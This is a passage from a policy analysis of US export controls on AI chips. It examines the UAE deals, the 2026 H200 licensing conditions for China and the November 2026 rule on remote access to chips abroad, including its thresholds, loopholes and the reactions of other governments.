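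The public terms therefore limit access to the chips but not the training done on them. A confidential limit on training may exist, but there is no sign of one in the Commerce Department's announcements or in G42's description of its compliance system.

### Negotiated terms or published rules

By negotiating, the US government can fit its terms to each recipient. G42 offered to build a monitoring system that would reveal more about the use of its chips than the AI Diffusion Rule required of anyone. Humain's promise about Huawei addressed a specific worry about Chinese technology. A state-backed company may also take a commitment more seriously when its own government has made one. That government can investigate employees and intermediaries whom US officials cannot reach.

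The United States had further leverage because the buyers wanted many more chips. A gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so 35,000 was a modest first installment. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive who negotiated with the Commerce Department, said the Abu Dhabi campus would need "a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). BIS could have released chips in stages as G42 showed it was keeping its promises. Instead, BIS lifted G42's license requirement two months after the UAE announced the first delivery, which left little time to learn from experience. The April 2027 deadline restores some of that leverage.

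Negotiated terms also make it hard to tell why one company gets better treatment than another. In July, BIS said it would "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, but gave no company-specific reasons. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a business affiliated with President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The investment does not prove that MGX bought favorable treatment, but a published standard would have made it easier to check whether it did.

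Other UAE companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which may review ordinary license applications, have no stated role. BIS says it will consider US interests and the applicant's record of compliance, so two similar companies could get different answers.

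Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Lawyers and industry groups could point out loopholes and confusing definitions in the AI Diffusion Rule because they could read it, but nobody outside the negotiations can do that for G42's or Humain's terms. Even the Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, wants Commerce to publish the security and reporting requirements. It argues that clear standards would help companies plan their investments and would hold all trusted partners to the same protocols. In April 2027, BIS may have to decide whether G42 keeps its access. Unless Commerce publishes the requirements, the public will have no way to judge whether G42 earned a renewal by complying.

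## Conditions on H200 sales to China since January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Individual licenses are confidential, but BIS published the nine certifications an exporter must make to qualify, in paragraph (dd) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748 of the EAR. Some concern the exporter's own sales, which BIS can check in the United States. Others concern what a Chinese data center will do after the chips arrive, and the exporter depends largely on what the data center tells it to make these.

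### Which chips and buyers qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory, matters especially for inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce an answer. The H200 is well below both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS probably set the limits just high enough to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, but the H200 still has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China.

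The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries, resale within China, and chips for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Tencent can therefore get case-by-case review for a data center in Shenzhen but not for one in Singapore, where US officials would probably find it easier to arrange an inspection.

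TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China have to enter the United States first, where a US laboratory can test them and the government can collect a 25% tariff. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation the day after BIS released the rule, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

### Who certifies what

The applicant makes all nine certifications, but much of the evidence for them comes from other parties. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate, but it did not name a method. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from what each certification covers.

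| Certification | Evidence | How BIS could find it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip specifications and number sold in the US | Exporter's technical and sales records | Compare them with laboratory results and US customers' purchases |
| No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Exporter's order book and production plans | Hear from US customers whose orders arrive late |
| China's share within the 50% limit | Exporter's cumulative sales | Add up export filings from every exporter |
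| No military or weapons use and no barred users | Buyer's statements and exporter's own screening | Check ownership records, intelligence or the buyer's premises |
| Know-your-customer procedures | Data center's description | Find a barred customer with an account |
| Remote users from eight places | Data center's customer list | Compare the list with billing records |
| Limits on trained weights and models | Promises from the data center and its customers | Find a model with someone who should not have it |
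| Physical security | Data center's description | Inspect the site, with Beijing's cooperation |
| Laboratory testing | Laboratory's certificate | Retest chips from the same shipment |

An applicant can also get case-by-case review by committing to submit the certification before export. BIS can therefore approve a license before seeing all the evidence.

BIS estimated that the rule would add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to collect a foreign cloud company's customer list and security plans. ArentFox Schiff warned exporters about the cost of gathering this information and the risk of certifying it. The risk is greatest for statements about the data center, because the exporter may be unable to independently check what the buyer told it.

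### The volume limit and the laboratory test

Under the 50% limit, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau can be at most half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. The US total runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. For a single chip model, the limit can be calculated by counting chips, so if US customers have received 1.2 million H200s, China and Macau may receive up to 600,000. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have an allowance of zero.

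BIS has to keep a running total across exporters for the limit to work. Suppose two companies each apply to ship 400,000 H200s before either has shipped any. Each can show that its own plan fits under the 600,000 limit, but together they would exceed it. BIS can catch this because it sees both applications, while the exporters may not know about each other's.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips are no higher than the application states. It must test a representative sample from each shipment. If 1% of the chips in a shipment were a faster model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the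 laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

This is probably the most reliable of the certifications, because an independent expert examines physical chips in the United States. It is also the least informative about training, because the laboratory finishes before the chips leave the country and cannot learn who later uses them or for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the test verifies "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities and functions, and does not define a security test.

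### Barred users and remote customers

The bans cover military, nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons uses, and remote access by military or intelligence users and listed organizations. The evidence on remote access is mainly the data center's own description of how it screens customers.

BIS also asks for a list of intended remote users who are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that covers nearly all its customers. BIS set no minimum rental size, so the list should include a student renting one chip for an afternoon as well as a developer renting 10,000. It also didn't explain how a provider should add customers who sign up later. A complete list would let officials investigate large customers before any chips leave the United States, but it would start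 to become outdated almost immediately.

Journalists have found reasons to doubt the screening of companies that buy or handle the chips. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, BIS approved a 17-month-old company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. The company's registered office in Beijing was empty, and the industrial park's managers had no record of it. Two of its main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. The newspaper had earlier found that an office of a second approved company, Maginfra, appeared unused. Analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker that is also on the Entity List.

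An empty office does not prove diversion, and neither company was itself reported to be on the Entity List. BIS told the newspaper that it reviews every application carefully for national security risks. But the reporters relied on corporate records and visits to the listed addresses, which are among the simplest checks. If BIS missed what they found, it is unlikely to notice a hidden customer several contracts further away. BIS may instead have known and approved the companies anyway, in which case it has not told the public why.

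### Limits on trained weights and models

If the data center or another end user rents out computing power, the provider and its customers must also obey the bans on military and weapons uses. They may not transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS authorization. They also may not "directly or indirectly" give a barred party remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips.

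Suppose Tencent rents 5,000 H200s to a Shanghai start-up named in the license application, and the start-up trains a medical model. The start-up could give a copy to another company named in the application, but it would need BIS's authorization to give one to a hospital that the application doesn't name. Without that authorization, it could still keep the weights and let the hospital query the model through an API, as long as no barred organization gained access to the model. "Algorithm" presumably means the trained model here.

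These terms are broader than ECCN 4E091, the 2025 control on closed weights. BIS did not restrict API access in 2025, but it now wants providers to block certain users from a model's outputs. The new terms also have no size threshold. A cloud company that trained a small translation model on H200s would apparently need permission to include it in a phone app, because every phone would receive a copy of the weights.

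BIS also made no exception for open models. Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including users whom no application could name, so a developer would seem to need authorization before publishing. Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of their models. It is unclear whether BIS meant to restrict this, and an exporter would have to ask BIS before certifying that a Chinese cloud company would comply.

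The terms are also narrower than they look. They apply only if the buyer or end user rents out computing. A carmaker that trained a model on its own H200s and had no cloud business would have made no promise about the weights under these terms, though the ban on military use would still cover the chips. A cloud company could try to avoid the terms by putting its own training chips in a separate subsidiary. BIS didn't say whether weights count as "trained on" the chips if only the last tenth of the training took place there. A developer could train a model on H200s, distill it into a second model on Chinese chips, and transfer the second one.

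It is also unclear whether disclosed users need authorization to receive weights. The promise covers transfers to a user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". BIS presumably meant that only undisclosed users need authorization, but the "or", read literally, could require it for disclosed users too.

BIS would find a breach difficult to prove, because a model's weights do not show which chips were used to train it. If investigators found a Tencent customer's model at a military laboratory, Tencent could say that the customer had trained it on Chinese chips or older Nvidia chips. BIS would need records of the training run to refute this, and the certification does not require anyone to keep them.

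These are also promises about the future, so a later breach by a customer does not necessarily make the exporter's original certification false. BIS can close this gap by repeating the promises as license conditions. Nvidia has said its approvals came with "strict conditions", but these are not public.

### No limit on the size of a training run

Paragraph (dd) limits who may use the chips and who may receive the resulting models, but not how large a model anyone may train. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap on total exports serves that purpose without distinguishing training from inference or counting a customer's operations.

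The drawback is that an approved civilian buyer may train as large a model as its chips allow. In January 2025, BIS planned to stop a German cloud company from renting chips to a Polish developer for a training run of 10^26 operations. A year later, its published terms for a Chinese developer contained no such limit.

The table shows estimates of what this could mean, based on license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. It uses the same assumptions as the table for the Gulf fleets and treats all the chips as H200s, although the records also cover AMD chips.

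| Fleet | Chips | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent's approvals | 150,000 | 20 days | 8 months |
| Alibaba's approvals | 75,000 | 39 days | 17 months |
| Baidu's approvals | 43,000 | 68 days | 2.4 years |
| Typical delivery to a large internet company | 10,000 | 293 days | 10 years |

If Tencent received all the chips BIS approved and put them in one cluster, it could match a leading training run in less than a year. The 10,000 chips that several companies actually received would be too slow to do that on their own. They could still add to a company's existing chips, or run inference so that those chips are free for training.

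Leaving out a limit on model size makes more sense if the main danger is military use, since a small model can be useful to an army even when a larger one is harmless. But the terms on model weights then have to keep civilian models from reaching military users, and those terms are among the hardest to check. If the main danger is that China will train more capable frontier models, the number of chips matters much more than buyers' promises about their customers.

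### Licenses and deliveries in 2026

Nvidia resisted some of the terms at first. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that in early February the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as drafted. Nvidia replied that it was an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf, according to The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*. Nvidia also said that "KYC is not the issue" and that the conditions had to be "commercially practical". Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the terms were not negotiable, according to *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* (Lahiri, 2026). It is unclear whether BIS softened the requirement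 before Nvidia began shipping.

BIS approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first sizable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, came in the following weeks.

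By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. China's National Development and Reform Commission had to approve each purchase, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The government wanted to reduce China's dependence on US technology, and regulators had earlier questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in its chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

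Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the new interim chief executive, who had just replaced Jensen Huang, gave no reason and said the company had no current plans to resume.

### Arguments about the conditions

Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia argues that Chinese customers will buy from foreign competitors if US terms are too burdensome. Beijing's import limits partly weaken both arguments, because the government held back large imports even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. Looser US conditions might therefore not have produced many more sales. Supporters of the sales can still say that the H200 is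 a generation behind Nvidia's main products, and that the 50% limit leaves US customers with more H200s than Chinese customers get, as well as the newer chips.

Nvidia also says that it "makes no sense" for China's military to depend on American technology. This argument is less convincing for a trained model than for a weapon that needs a steady supply of parts, because the military could keep using the model's weights on other chips after Nvidia stopped selling to China.

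Critics mostly doubt that BIS can keep the chips from military users. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. The following week, the committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

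Mast released the license records in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. The records also included approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China. The four companies accounted for 31% of the chips approved, not of those delivered.

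The Pentagon's list is also separate from the tests in paragraph (dd), which use the EAR's own lists and definitions of military users, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still be eligible for H200s. Some buyers joined that list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, the disagreement between two departments about the same companies is a reason for careful case-by-case review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If that report is accurate, the agencies best able to recognize a military customer may have had little influence on some decisions.

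The Commerce Department responds that the rule added significant security requirements that exporters must meet to avoid a presumption of denial. This is true of the application process. But a buyer's promise to control access and weights is useful only to the extent that BIS can check it, and the published certifications don't require usage logs or later reports from the data center.

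## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

While BIS was deciding which Chinese companies could buy H200s, those companies could generally rent H200s, or newer chips that BIS would not let them buy, from data centers in other countries. They needed no license because BIS did not treat renting as an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. It covers foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It applies to both training and inference, with one exception.

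### Renting before the rule

When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results while the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing remote computing capacity like this was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center could therefore rent a Chinese customer chips that an exporter would have needed a license to ship to that customer.

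The opinions mattered more once AI developers needed thousands of chips and could rent them by the hour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies trying to get around limits on shipments.

BIS first tried to limit what customers trained on rented chips by issuing a policy statement, on May 13, 2025, rather than changing its regulations. It warned that the existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to chips used to train AI models. An exporter might need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew that the company would use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already had the chips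 might also need a license, as might Americans who helped with the training. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training even if the company had not violated the EAR.

This guidance applied to training runs of any size, but only if someone knew what the model was for. It would probably not apply to a Malaysian operator renting 10,000 chips to a Chinese internet company to train a general-purpose model, even if an army later found the model useful.

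Some members of Congress wanted to regulate the renting itself. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, and there is also a Senate version. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advised companies to expect more customer checks and to document individual transactions.

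In November BIS took a different approach that did not depend on the bill. It attached the license requirement to the chips rather than to the rental service, which let it keep part of its 2009 position. The drawback is that the rule applies only when someone exports chips or changes their use abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, which the bill would cover.

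### What section 744.24 requires

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. The control also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

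China is the main target, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 members of D:5 in early 2025, including Russia, Iran, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua. A Lebanese bank would count toward the threshold in the same way as a Chinese AI developer.

The table applies these terms to some invented cases, using H200s at about 15,800 TPP each.

| Case | License under section 744.24? | Reason |
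| --- | --- | --- |
| A Polish developer rents 50,000 chips in Germany to train a frontier model | No | The customer is not from a D:5 country or Macau |
| A Chinese start-up rents 700 chips in Poland | No | 11.1 million TPP is below the threshold |
| The start-up rents 800 chips there instead | Yes | 12.7 million TPP is above it |
| A Chinese company's London subsidiary rents 800 chips in Poland | Yes | The parent's headquarters counts |
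| A Chinese retailer rents 5,000 chips in Poland to recommend products | Probably not | BIS exempts commercial recommender systems |
| A Chinese start-up rents 800 chips in Texas | Apparently not | The chips have not left the United States |

BIS reviews applications case by case, so Chinese companies can still get permission to rent large clusters. This is more lenient than its January 2026 policy of presuming denial for chips shipped to a Chinese company's own data center abroad. BIS may think an independent operator is more likely than a Chinese owner to monitor the chips. But the operator earns money from the customer, which gives it a reason not to look too closely.

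The rule also covers later changes of use. Under the EAR, a change in how an item is used can count as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. Suppose a Polish cloud company has no Chinese customers when it buys chips in March, rents 500 H200s to a Chinese developer in June, and wants to rent the developer another 300 in October. The cloud company itself must get a license for the October contract, because it would take the developer's total above 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty applies to whoever has the chips, even if they were not a party to the original sale.

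The control also applies when a manufacturer builds the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempts foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS did not allow that exemption here.

BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Indirect access also counts, so if a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 chips and sublets them to a company in Shenzhen, the data center is providing computing power to that company. Whether the data center would need a license depends on what it knew, and the EAR's definition of knowledge makes it risky not to ask who is using the chips.

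### What 760 chips can do

A threshold of 12 million TPP is equal to about 760 H200s, or a few hundred of the newest chips. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that much capacity gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

A run of 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years. The table compares this with smaller and larger runs. The last row uses the earlier illustration of how large the biggest runs might have become by November 2026.

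| Training run | Operations | Time at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| A tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| The Diffusion Rule's threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Illustrative frontier run | 1.3 × 10^27 | 137 years |

A Chinese developer could therefore train a model like Kimi K2 without exceeding the threshold, though the experiments and failed runs that usually come first would take additional time. It could not train a frontier model within the threshold in any useful period. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 33,000 H200s, or 43 times the threshold. BIS could have set the threshold much higher if it had only wanted to prevent frontier training.

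The low threshold also restricts inference. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has barely enough to hold Kimi K2's trillion weights at one byte each. A company with 760 chips could run about 95 copies of the model, enough for a modest service but probably not for one with hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese company that wants to run a larger service on rented chips abroad needs a licensed provider, even if it never trains anything there.

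In exchange, BIS gained a simpler rule. To comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's promises about training, a cloud company might have had to find out whether a customer was training a model and how many operations the run would take. Under section 744.24, the company mostly needs to know who the customer is and how many chips the customer has rented. Ordinary business records show both if the customer is honest about its ownership.

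TPP measures speed, though, so the threshold is only a rough guide to how much computing a customer does. A company that rents 750 H200s for a year can do 27 times as much computing as one that rents 10,000 for a day. If BIS looks at the capacity a customer has at any one time, only the second company would exceed the threshold.

It is also unclear how to count several customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as applying to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H200s from the same data center. Each is far below the threshold, but together they have 2,000 chips, or nearly 32 million TPP. The phrase "aggregate TPP" suggests adding them up. Doing so would stop a developer from renting through 20 shell companies, but a small customer could also lose access because of how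 much unrelated customers had rented.

### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Large cloud companies often connect their sites in roughly this way. The firm suggests they consider separating the computing they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

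Data centers with different owners and no shared network are harder to cover. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500, and the operators might not know about each other. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 months. Training a single model on all of them would be awkward, because chips working on the same run have to exchange data frequently. If the company built a fast network between the sites, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked.

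Inference doesn't need such a network. The company could put copies of its model at all ten sites and send each user's questions to whichever was free. Splitting a rental is more useful for running a chatbot than for training a model, although training seems to worry BIS more. BIS could address split rentals by having operators report their large D:5 customers, then adding up the totals itself.

### The exemption for recommender systems

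BIS made one exception based on how the chips are used. It does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", citing those of online shops and social networks as examples. These systems predict which products, videos or posts a person is likely to respond to. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have large businesses outside China. But these companies also develop language models and can use the same chips for both purposes. Some recent recommender systems have the same basic design as language models and also require training.

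Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H200s in Poland, using 4,300 to recommend videos and 700 to develop a language model. If the 4,300 exempt chips don't count, the company is using about 11 million TPP and its provider needs no license. If it moves 100 of those chips to the language model, it is using 12.7 million and the provider needs one. Because the customer, the machines and the monthly bill would stay the same, the provider could detect the change only by looking at the work itself or relying on what the customer told it. BIS mostly avoided this problem by counting chips.

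Operators could reduce the problem by putting recommender work on separate servers and having customers promise not to use those servers for anything else. They could also compare the number of chips with the number of people using the customer's app, since a retailer with few shoppers should not need 20,000 chips to recommend products. Neither measure would prove what the chips had run. Some products will also be hard to classify, such as a shopping assistant that uses a language model to advise shoppers.

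BIS's explanation for the exemption is not entirely convincing. The dangers it cites to justify the rule include "weaponized disinformation," and recommender systems largely determine how many people see a false story on social media. BIS may have meant only that recommender systems are less dangerous than general-purpose models, which could also help with weapons and hacking. It may also have wanted to avoid disrupting Chinese companies' ordinary business in other countries and reducing the income of the data centers that serve them.

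### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The second main part of the rule is the ordinary license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers chips sent there to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

BIS now sees license applications for these countries before the chips leave, so it can attach conditions, including limits on training. It has less opportunity to do this with American companies, because recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion for American companies doesn't apply to section 744.24,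 so a US cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a license but still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company.

BIS also threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the export control system. BIS could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

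The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement for chips. Without that requirement, a German cloud company doesn't need a license exception, so it no longer has to make the promises about training that came with one. It can rent a Polish developer enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, which the 2025 rule would have prevented. Poland also no longer has a national allocation.

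BIS kept two parts of the old rule: the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Under that reach, the EAR can cover chips made abroad with US technology wherever they go. BIS needed to keep this reach because section 744.24 applies to data centers in any foreign country, and Taiwanese factories make most of the chips in those data centers.

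The November rule also made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to license requirements to show that a new chip is not advanced. This provision concerns access to factories and does not directly affect what anyone trains.

### BIS's reasons and the dispute over past deployments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. It called the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country, even to a site elsewhere, but the company could get the same computing power by renting. BIS also warned that advanced models could help D:5 countries develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and steal algorithms.

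In the same press release, BIS said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS staff will have to interpret terms that other agencies chose, such as "linked" and "recommender", although the authorship does not affect the rule's meaning.

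The main legal dispute concerns data centers that were already serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS treated renting out computing capacity as outside its regulations. A company that relied on those opinions when it built a data center would have good reason to object if BIS now claimed that it had needed a license all along.

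BIS could reply that its opinions concerned the rental service, while its controls on chips had always depended partly on what the exporter knew about their use. It could also cite the May 2025 guidance, which warned cloud companies about some kinds of training. That reply is reasonable when the customer had known military links, but much weaker when a data center rented chips to a Chinese game company, because the guidance did not cover that customer and BIS had not yet written section 744.24. The answer could determine whether exporters and operators face penalties for sales they made before November 2026.

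BIS gave data centers that were already above the threshold 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue their existing services. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions".

BIS may have threatened restrictions rather than fines because of how the EAR defines a transfer. If a data center served the same Chinese customer in the same way on November 18 and November 20, nothing changed hands and the use stayed the same, so there was probably no transfer. BIS can still refuse to license the operator's next shipment, which could be as serious as a fine for a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

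Ninety days is also a short time for a foreign operator that may never have applied to BIS before. BIS's review can take 90 days, and longer if the review period is paused for negotiations over conditions. Operators that apply late may have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking their future chip supply.

### Early reactions

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years. He said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But BIS may still let Chinese companies rent those chips after case-by-case review.

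Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the limit and quoted a complaint that it would "definitely hurt business". Section 744.24 is much stricter for a large provider. Under Nvidia's limit, a company with 20,000 H200s that earned the same from each chip could rent 9,800 to Chinese customers, about 13 times as many as BIS allows without a license. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues.

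Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that used their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Singapore could seek an arrangement like the UAE's, in which approved companies no longer need a license.

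Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had officially communicated them, and that it was investigating alleged re-exports of chips.

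Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not agree to similar ones for companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The conditions he described concern where companies may sell chips they make in Malaysia, not renting them out. BIS doesn't need Malaysia's agreement to enforce Section 744.24, since it applies the rule to the companies that supply or hold the chips. But US officials would find it much harder to check a data center in Johor if the Malaysian government objected.

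China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry named a specific response. The rule is awkward for Beijing partly because of its own import policy. Chinese companies could make up for some of the H200s held up in Hong Kong by renting chips abroad, but many of those rentals now need a US license.

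## Allowing inference while restricting training

The November 2026 rule counts a Chinese customer's rented chips in nearly the same way whether the customer uses them for training or inference. In January 2025, by contrast, BIS wanted data centers abroad to rent out chips for inference but not for frontier training by companies outside the trusted group.

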